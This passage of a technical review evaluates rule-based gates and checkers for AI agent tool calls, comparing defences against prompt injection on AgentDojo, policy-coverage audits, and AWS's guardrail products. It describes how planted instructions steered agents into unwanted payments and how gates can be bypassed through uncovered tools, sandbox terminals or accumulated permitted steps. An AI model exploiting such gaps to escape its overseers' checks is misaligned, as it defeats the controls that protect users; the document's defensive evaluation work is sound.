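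A very simple program did better at this job. It failed any conversation in which the task called for a change and the log contained none, or the reverse. It caught all 11 but also failed two of the 55 correct conversations. It cannot detect a change with the wrong content. A company using it must specify which requests should lead to a change, which takes much less work than writing out the correct final database.

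### Planted instructions in a bank

Yu and colleagues compared their rules with four other defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma as the agent throughout. One was Progent, by Shi and colleagues, which has a model write a new policy for each user request and checks every call against it. The other three come with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign success | User's task completed under attack |
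| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 77.1% | 66.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| Removing tools the task should not need | 11.8% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS rules | 0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Progent's 16.7-point drop in benign success is statistically significant, but the 8.3-point drop under the NOMOS rules and the gap between the two systems are not. With only 16 user tasks, even a fairly large difference can be due to chance. The difference in tasks completed under attack, 67.4% against 52.1%, is significant.

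The developers of NOMOS ran this comparison under unequal conditions. They could test only Progent's automatic version because its public code includes no handwritten policies. On AgentDojo as a whole, Progent's developers report 0% attack success with handwritten policies and 1.0% with automatic ones, which also lowered benign success by about 3 points. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for the bank. They revised it after a confirmation clause blocked legitimate tasks, so the benign score comes from tasks they had already used to adjust the policy.

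All 16 attacks that got past Progent involved just four user tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The request doesn't specify an account, so a policy written from it cannot limit where the money goes. The NOMOS policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It stopped these attacks, but it also refused the legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill.

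Gemma tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 gated pairs, and the gate blocked it every time. But the 0% attack success rate leaves out some harm. In eight pairs, Gemma responded to the planted instructions by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the policy permits. Llama did the same in 11 of 140 pairs and sent a total of $41,250. AgentDojo counted none of these payments as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker.

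The benchmark can also overstate how often attacks succeed. On Slack tasks, it recorded a 10.5% attack success rate against the gated Llama agent, although the gate had blocked every harmful call in those cases. For the attacker's goal in those cases, the scorer counts every call the agent attempted, even if the gate blocked it.

The cost of blocking varied greatly between settings. These are Gemma's results:

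| Setting | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with it | Benign success without the gate | Benign success with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In Slack, users often ask for something like a summary of an article that a colleague has posted. The agent has to open the link in the colleague's post, but the gate blocks it because the user did not name the link, a rule that cannot distinguish this request from an attack.

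A rule that uses more of the history can be less restrictive. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE blocks an outgoing message only if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data. The agent could then send a summary of a public article, but the rule would not stop it from following a planted instruction to send a harmful message that contains no secret. They report that on AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as an existing method of tracking information flow, and that agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE.

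### Logic rules, heuristics and a model as the decider

*ToolGuardian* compares logic rules, ordinary code with scores and thresholds (the heuristics), and a language model with written instructions, giving each the same facts to test whether the form of the rules matters. The test used 20 prepared scenarios instead of live agents. Some had a single call, and others combined calls that are harmless alone, such as reading customer records from a database and then updating a project on GitHub.

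All three deciders got all 20 scenarios right. The researchers had developed the scenarios and the rules together, so this mostly confirms that each version expressed the intended policy. It is weak evidence of how any of them would do on new cases.

The tests with weakened versions are more informative:

| Decider | Correct | False blocks | Missed violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the three, complete | 20 | 0 | 0 |
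| Model without explicit rules | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Heuristics without rules on combinations | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Heuristics simplified further | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The published scores imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios called for a block, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 14. The model without explicit rules did barely better, although it still had all the facts.

*ToolGuardian* also tested whether the deciders could reject malicious tools before an agent uses them, with eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. Given the tools' descriptions, a record of their system calls and the effects of trial runs, each decider rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. When an analysis of the source code was added, the logic rules and the model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, while the heuristics rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones.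 The analysis also revealed powerful functions in legitimate tools, such as running commands, and the deciders differed in how harshly they treated these functions.

### How far the results carry over to stronger agents

Most of these agents are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Reddy and colleagues also tested their four gates with gpt-5.2, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran the trial only once, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. OpenAI has since released newer models, including gpt-5.6 Sol, which Im used as a judge.

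The overall gain depends on how many tasks trigger the gate and how much the gate helps on those tasks:

| Agent | Tasks with a refusal | Gain on those tasks | Contribution to overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini | 26 of 50 | 19.2 points | 10.0 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 18 of 50 | 33.3 points | 12.0 points |

The stronger agent triggered the gates on fewer tasks but recovered better after a refusal, so the gates helped it about as much as they helped the weaker agent. This benefit must eventually shrink if agents keep attempting fewer forbidden calls. If a future agent attempts one in only 5% of tasks, a perfect gate can add at most 5 percentage points.

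False blocks do not necessarily become rarer as agents improve, because a gate that miscalculates baggage fees will refuse a correct baggage change from any agent. In the gpt-5.2 trial, three tasks in which the gates refused calls had worse results than the same tasks without gates. A company with a very reliable agent could therefore lose some task success by adding a gate. It might still want one, because a single forbidden transfer can cost more than many failed bookings.

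Results on planted instructions may carry over better to other models, at least for the calls that the rules cover. A gate applies the same rules whichever model proposes the call, and the NOMOS rules blocked every attempt by Gemma and Llama to pay the attacker in the banking tests. How much protection a gate adds depends on the model, and one that Yu and colleagues tried refused most attacks before the gate had anything to block. The rules would probably still hinder legitimate work in Slack, since even a perfect agent has to open links that the user did not name.

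## Audits of how much of a written policy gets encoded

In their trials, Yu and colleagues counted only violations of the clauses they had encoded by hand. Testing a gate against its own rules is even less informative. If the gate refuses every call that breaks its rules, researchers who check the allowed calls against the same rules will find no violations, even if the gate encodes only one rule from a hundred-page manual. A perfect score shows that the gate enforces its rules, but not how much of the manual those rules cover.

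*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines complete success as agreement between the written policy and the encoded one on every decision, in every situation the deployed system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous. An audit is a cruder substitute, in which someone lists the written policy's requirements and records which ones the encoded rules test.

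### Eighty-eight rules for a medical-records agent

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, carried out such an audit. One of their test cases was MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up patient records or orders medication. It has no safety policy, so they had language models write one with 88 rules. They then sorted the rules by hand:

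| Status | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| Out of scope, such as information or demands on the computer system instead of the agent | 31 |
| In scope, but no deterministic check can guarantee it | 23 |
| Checkable, but needs medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units | 10 |
| Checkable, and the benchmark already enforced it | 1 |
| Checkable, and the researchers coded it | 23 |

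Without the checks, an agent using GPT-5 and the same eight tools broke at least one of the 23 coded rules in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of 50 tasks in which the user tried to provoke a violation. With the checks, the reported rate is 0% for both. The researchers inferred this rate rather than measuring it, since the checks reject every call that breaks a coded rule. These rates do not cover the 33 in-scope rules that nothing enforced.

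They also sorted the rules of two other benchmarks, the τ²-bench airline and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car:

| Policy | Rules in scope | Checkable by deterministic code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Most of the 93 need only simple code, such as a check that the customer asking for a cancellation is the one named on the ticket. Only five, all medical, need rules about earlier events or data flow.

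Hong and colleagues judged that code could check 74% of the rules they studied, but the share is probably lower for an ordinary company handbook. They reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that 68 gave the agent either no safety policy or only a vague goal, such as using tools only when "absolutely necessary". They took the airline and car policies from the five benchmarks with concrete rules. They also didn't code every rule they judged checkable. For the medical agent, they coded 23 of 34.

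Broader measures find problems that the encoded rules miss. When the researchers enforced every checkable rule on CAR-bench, the benchmark's own policy score, which relies partly on a model judge, was 97%. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on τ²-bench. They encoded the parts of three customer-service policies that a gate can enforce, and the gate let through no call that broke them. A model judge that also considered the rest of each policy still flagged 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without a gate.

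Some of those flags were mistakes. For example, the judge flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that the gate had allowed because the line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that nobody had encoded. The true violation rate therefore lies somewhere between zero, which is the rate measured against the encoded rules, and an upper figure that is uncertain because the judge makes mistakes.

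### Cedar rules generated from the same policy

Coding rules by hand is slow. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock had a language model translate the same 88-rule policy into Cedar. They replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules and counted the runs in which the rules blocked a call. The table compares their results with the violations that Hong and colleagues reported. A "write" is an attempt to add something to a patient's record.

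| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs breaking the 23 hand-coded rules | Runs blocked by Cedar | Runs with a write that Cedar blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | General web requests | 39% | 91 of 300 (30.3%) | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Eight specialised tools | 23% | 173 of 300 (57.7%) | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | The eight tools with hand-coded checks | 0% | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 85 of 86 |
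| Adversarial | General web requests | 78% | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Eight specialised tools | 62% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | The eight tools with hand-coded checks | 0% | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 32 of 32 |

Cedar's block rate is lower in both rows for general web requests, although Mondl and colleagues describe it as "consistently higher" and attribute this to their rules covering more of the policy. Where the rate is higher, the extra blocks could come from wider coverage or from rules that refuse permitted calls, and the block rate alone doesn't show which.

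A single rule that banned all writing would also have scored 89 out of 89, and none of the ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation. Two rules that require the user to confirm a write test the same condition, and each fired 416 times across the study. The policy requires confirmation, so many of these blocks may be correct. A live agent might ask the user and then try again, but the study used only replays and did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

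There are other signs of false blocks:

- With the eight specialised tools, 94 of the blocked runs contained no write at all. The paper describes such runs as impossible to block.
- Hong and colleagues report that 67% of ordinary tasks succeeded with their checks in place. If the replayed runs are the same ones, Cedar blocked at least 67 of those successes, because it left only 133 runs unblocked. Some of these blocks could still be correct, since an agent can complete a task and break the policy on the way.
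- About a third of all rule firings (917 of 2,758) came from rules that are not in the written policy. The researchers had copied them from the hand-coded checks to make the comparison fair. One of these rules fired 280 times. It rejects any order for a medical service whose stated priority is not "stat", or immediate, while the policy forbids marking an order "stat" unless the user asked for it.

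The paper also never states how many of the 88 rules the Cedar version covers. Comments in the published code describe the policy as 56 bullet points in eight sections. The Cedar rules labelled as coming from the policy refer to 17 of those points, and four sections have no such rules. One bullet point can contain several requirements, so the 17 points might contain more or fewer requirements than the 23 rules coded by hand. Settling this would require a list matching each Cedar rule to the requirements it tests, and a person to judge a sample of blocked calls against the policy.

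### What escapes a gate

Some requirements are missing because nobody has got round to encoding them. Others are hard or impossible to enforce by checking tool calls.

An agent may make a harmful statement without making a forbidden call. Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to mislead agents. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong amount for a customer's bill. Software can prevent some of this harm by supplying the wording instead of the model. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest that a program display a standard summary after a cancellation.

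The gate can only block actions, so it can't catch an agent's failure to act. The medical policy requires an agent to stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version enforces only the first duty, by blocking the next tool call after an error, so an agent that stops but never mentions the error passes the check.

Judgement terms such as "reasonable" or "necessary" have no exact equivalent in code. The medical policy allows an agent to retrieve only what it needs. Mondl and colleagues turned this into a limit of 50 records per query because legitimate queries in the recordings typically asked for ten or fewer. Under this limit, an agent can still retrieve 40 records it does not need, but it cannot retrieve 60 in one query even when it needs them all.

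Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. Under the same limit, an agent can make 20 queries for 50 records each and collect 1,000. As with the seven-calls rule, a checker needs the history to catch this, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) includes a formal argument that some errors are unavoidable without it. A running total would stop this agent, but only if someone had anticipated the pattern.

Finally, the agent may act through a tool that the rules do not cover. The Cedar rule against backdating lists three specialised tools for writing to a patient's record but omits the general-purpose tool `post_request`, which the confirmation rules do list. As written, the rules would require an agent using `post_request` to get confirmation but would let it enter any date. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues instead refuses any call whose effects it cannot determine. On DTap it refused 5,792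 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands. Even this gate fails if a tool bypasses it.

### Sorting the four debt-collection rules

The four rules from Regulation F differ in how much of each a gate can test:

| Rule | What code can test | What remains | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling hours | The local time at each recorded location, and any recorded consent or court permission | Other circumstances that make an unusual hour convenient | Almost fully encodable |
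| Inconvenient times | Times that someone has recorded as inconvenient | Times that the collector "should know" are inconvenient | Partly encodable |
| Repeated calls | Seven calls in seven days, and the seven-day wait after a conversation | Intent to harass, and an open-ended list of facts that rebut the presumptions | Partly encodable |
| Validation information | Whether a complete notice went out within five days | Sending the notice, and whether the stated debt is correct | Not enforceable by blocking; needs a timer |

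The part of the rule left unencoded in each row leads to different errors. The encoded calling-hours rule lacks part of an exception, so the gate will refuse some calls that the law permits. The encoded rule on inconvenient times lacks part of a prohibition, so the gate will allow some calls that the law forbids. The encoded rule on repeated calls can cause both errors, since it blocks an eighth call that another law requires and allows five calls made to wear the consumer down.

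Even a collector that encoded all four rules as far as possible would not have covered all of Regulation F, which also restricts calls to workplaces, contact with people who have an attorney, and threats of arrest, among other things. An audit therefore has to start from the whole regulation rather than from the rules already selected.

### How to report coverage

A single percentage is easy to misread, because it depends on what one divides by. The 23 hand-coded medical rules are 26% of the policy's 88 rules, 40% of the 57 in scope, and 68% of the 34 that code could check. A report should therefore give the counts, and list the requirements that nobody encoded. It should also give separate error figures for each group, since each group fails differently:

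| Group | False blocks | Missed violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded | Refusals caused by a wrong rule or a wrong fact | Approvals caused by a wrong rule or a wrong fact |
| Partly encoded | As above, plus refusals that a missing exception would have prevented | As above, plus breaches of the part left out |
| Left out | None, because no rule can fire | Every breach, unless another rule happens to stop it |
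| In the code but not in the document | Every refusal of a call that the document permits | None, because the document contains no such requirement |

Without the last group, refusals that have no basis in the policy, such as those caused by the rule about "stat" orders, would look like evidence of coverage.

By this standard, Hong and colleagues clearly count what they encoded and left out, but they don't count false blocks or breaches of the rules they left out. Their checks raised task success from 59% to 67%, which suggests that false blocks did little damage. Mondl and colleagues report none of these counts.

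To count missed violations, people have to read a random sample of complete runs, including the conversation, and compare them with the original written policy. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers find no breach of a requirement in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Tests can cover situations that rarely occur in a sample. *ToolGuardian* recommends test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, as well as mutation tests, in which an engineer introduces an error into a rule to see whether any test fails. If someone changes the 9 p.m. limit to 10 p.m. and every test still passes, no test covers a call at 9:30. Mutation tests work only on rules that exist, so the independent scenarios must be based on the policy document to expose a requirement that nobody encoded.

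## The record of deployed systems

AWS sells an answer checker and a gate for tool calls, and documents the limits of both in detail. Much less is public about how well either works for the companies that use them.

### Amazon's answer checker

AWS introduced its Automated Reasoning checks in preview on 3 December 2024. Customers had to request access and could use the checks only in the Oregon region (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). AWS made them generally available in six regions on 6 August 2025. When it announced a seventh region, AWS repeated its claim of "up to 99% accuracy", again without naming a dataset (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026).

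The checker sees only the text that the customer's application sends to it. AWS lists several other limits:

- It handles only US English.
- It needs the complete answer, so it cannot check text while the model is still producing it.
- It does not detect planted instructions or answers that are off the topic.
- Each source document can have at most 50,000 characters. A customer has to split a longer one and merge the results.

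The second limit makes the checker a poor fit for a debt collector's telephone agent. The agent would have to finish composing each reply and then wait for the check, which takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, while the consumer heard nothing.

AWS also advises customers to keep each encoded policy to one domain, such as human resources or finance. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*, a guardrail configuration accepts at most two such policies, so a chatbot covering three domains needs a second configuration or a broader policy.

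AWS also generates a "fidelity report" for each uploaded document. The report scores the encoded policy's coverage and accuracy, and links every rule to the statements it came from. Those links could save an auditor a lot of work, but a coverage score is hard to interpret without a list of the requirements the encoding left out.

### Amazon's gate

The gate, AgentCore Policy, is newer. AWS announced the preview on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

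Its rules can use fewer facts than Cedar itself allows. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can read the caller's identity and the tool call's arguments, and customers cannot define new entity types. AWS also supplies the current UTC time. The calling-hours rule read the UTC offset from a stored record about the consumer. These rules cannot do that, so the dialler would need a time-zone argument, which the model would fill in. An agent that wrote "Eastern" for a consumer in California could then call her at 7:30 a.m. A temporal rule could prevent this by requiring the time zone to match the result of a recent lookup.

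The size limits in AWS's *Limitations* are generous for a short list of prohibitions. An engine can hold 1,000 policies, but those for one resource can total only 200 KB. If all 1,000 applied to one resource, they could average only about 200 bytes each, slightly less than the size of the calling-hours prohibition.

AWS analyses a whole set of rules before attaching it to a gateway, and refuses to attach the set if the analysis finds a logical error. But customers can relax the checks on individual policies. The sample command in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* creates a policy with validation set to ignore all findings.

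AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the gate as intercepting all agent traffic that goes through AgentCore gateways. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list an option, added in June 2026, that makes an AWS-hosted agent accept requests only from the customer's gateway. This stops callers from bypassing the gateway to reach the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from bypassing the gateway to reach other systems. The same month, AWS gave hosted agents terminal access to their sandboxes, and a command run there might reach a text-message service directly unless the customer's network settings prevent it.

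Some of the newer controls are also weaker than their names suggest:

- The gateway's rate limits, added in August, count requests per second or per minute. If enforcement fails because of a temporary error, the request goes through.
- AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a temporal limit on calls, which counts only one session, is "not a security control against a determined caller".
- When a customer adds or changes a temporal rule, AWS ends the active sessions that use such rules. Each new session starts with an empty history, so correcting one rule resets the counts for the others.

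In September, AWS added hooks to its managed program for running agents. Before each tool call, a hook can run the customer's own function, which returns allow or deny. The function could look up the consumer's address and call history in the agency's database to apply the calling-hours and seven-calls rules, without relying on arguments the model supplies. The agency would have to write and test this function itself.

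### Two kinds of guardrail

Vendors use the word "guardrail" for rule engines and for models that judge text. AWS now lets customers combine both in one policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can screen the inputs and outputs of tool calls for planted instructions, harmful content and sensitive data. In one of AWS's examples, the condition for blocking a call is:

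```
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"],
    [context.input.userMessage])["VIOLENCE"]
    .confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.7"))
};
```

The comparison with 0.7 is deterministic, but the score is a model's estimate of whether the message is violent. Proofs about Cedar do not cover that estimate. A threshold that is too low blocks legitimate requests, and one that is too high lets harmful ones through.

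| AWS control | What decides | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reasoning checks | A solver, after models have translated the text | Returns a verdict, blocks nothing |
| AgentCore rules on arguments and identity | The rule engine | Blocks the call |
| Guardrail conditions in AgentCore | A threshold on a model's score | Blocks the call |
| Hooks before tool calls | The customer's own function | Blocks the call |

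Other vendors offer both kinds of product. Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields use trained models to screen text for attacks. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, where a policy file determines which files and network addresses it can reach. Red Hat also starts with containment. In *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, Ableidinger (2026) notes that an agent running on a laptop can typically access everything its user can, including credentials in memory, and recommends restricting what the agent can reach and adding identity and governance controls.

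Containment complements a gate. A sandbox that blocks every network address except the gateway's would prevent an agent from using the terminal to bypass the gateway. But the sandbox could not distinguish a lawful debt-collection call from one made at 5 a.m., because both use the same address.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies buy answer checkers partly to avoid liability for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt had asked about them after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. He bought full-price tickets, flew and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications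 after travel.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that its answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Such decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline never explained how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

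An answer checker could have caught the error, because the correct rule was already on the airline's website. A policy model might express it like this:

```
(=> requestedAfterTravel (not bereavementRefund))
```

The verdict would then depend on how the models translated the conversation. Moffatt had not yet flown when he asked, so there are two plausible translations:

| Translation | Premise | Conclusion | Verdict |
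| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the application the chatbot invited | `requestedAfterTravel = true` | `bereavementRefund = true` | Invalid |
| Describes Moffatt at the time of the chat | `requestedAfterTravel = false` | `bereavementRefund = true` | Valid, if the policy grants refunds on requests made before travel |

With the second translation, the checker would approve the sentence that misled him. It would also approve that sentence if the policy model had no variable for the time of the application.

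AWS's checks only report findings, so even after an Invalid verdict, the airline's software would have had to withhold the answer. In the published test, the strictest setting rejected 98% of wrong answers but also 85% of correct ones, so an airline that withheld every rejected answer would need many more staff to reply to customers. For a question as common as bereavement fares, the chatbot could display the paragraph from the policy instead of generating an answer.

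A checker might also affect the legal question of reasonable care. A company that tested its answers and withheld the failures would have evidence that it took care, but if it recorded an Invalid verdict and sent the answer anyway, that record would be evidence against it.

### Performance in use

Almost all the public evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them. AWS's announcements and documentation cover features, regions and quotas, but not how often customers' gates block legitimate calls, how many violations get through, or how many customers have switched enforcement off. No independent audit or customer study with such figures appears to be public for AWS's products or the comparable ones, so it is unclear how well they work in practice.

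Engineers outside AWS have published a few trials. YOU tested the answer checker on a medical document and found a rule that the document did not contain. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates one policy that blocks violent content and another that permits everything else. Such trials can show that a feature works or has a fault, but they can't show how often either happens with real customers.

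According to AWS's release notes, AgentCore came within the scope of the company's SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports in June 2026. For these standard reports, outside auditors examine a service provider's internal controls. They do not test whether a debt collector's encoded rules match Regulation F.

Customers could produce better evidence themselves, because the gate has a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* quotes advice in the console to test policies in this mode first to avoid "unintended denials". For each policy in this mode, AWS counts the requests for which the decision would have changed if the policy had been enforced.

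That count combines correct blocks and false ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed calls, the count would be 590, including 495 lawful calls, and someone would have to read a sample to estimate how many were lawful. AWS correctly treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the policy will not block current traffic, but a rule that can never apply would also produce a count of zero.

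The same mode also lets a customer turn off enforcement for one policy or for the whole engine. If the whole engine is set to record only, no policy can stop a call. A company under pressure from false blocks might turn enforcement off and forget to turn it back on. The share of engines set to record only would be a useful measure of how tolerable customers find their gates.

### What a decision log can prove

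Besides blocking calls, a gate can leave a record for auditors. Suppose a debt collector's gate has stored this entry:

```
time:      2026-07-09T14:30:00Z
action:    place_call
input:     consumer C-1041, time zone Eastern
rule set:  version 12
decision:  allow
```

Because the engine is deterministic, an auditor who reruns the request with version 12 of the rules should get the same answer. The decision was right for these inputs, since the calling-hours rule does not apply at 10:30 a.m. Eastern. But the consumer lives in California, where it was 7:30 a.m. The log accurately records the time zone the gate used, which was wrong, so replaying the request will reproduce the mistake. To find it, the auditor has to compare the entry with something the gate did not use, such as the consumer's address file or a recording of the call.

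| Auditor's question | Can the log answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Which inputs did the gate receive? | Yes, if it stored them in full |
| Did the engine apply the rules correctly? | Yes, by replaying the request with the same rule set |
| Were the inputs true? | No |
| Do the rules match the law? | No |
| Did the gate enforce the decision? | Only if the log also records the enforcement mode |
| Did the agent act through another route? | No |

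An auditor needs to know the enforcement mode to count prevented violations, because an engine that only records still computes denials but lets the calls go ahead.

Replaying a temporal rule also requires the earlier events. InfoQ reports that the published code for Dogwood, Amazon's language for such rules, comes with a list of what a production system needs, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. If someone deletes one of the week's first seven calls from the history, the engine will count the eighth as the seventh and allow it, which is the correct decision for the altered history. The list also includes a retention policy, because tool-call histories contain sensitive data. If the company deletes the history before an audit, the auditor cannot reproduce the decision.

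For temporal policies, AWS publishes summary metrics by default but makes records of individual evaluations available only after the customer enables tracing. An auditor with only the metrics could see that 590 calls were blocked, but not what happened to consumer C-1041.

Guardrail conditions leave a weaker record than ordinary rules. If the log contains a violence score of 0.72 and a threshold of 0.7, an auditor can confirm that the gate should have blocked the message. But the auditor cannot tell from those two numbers why the model produced a score of 0.72, and a later version of the model may score the same message differently.
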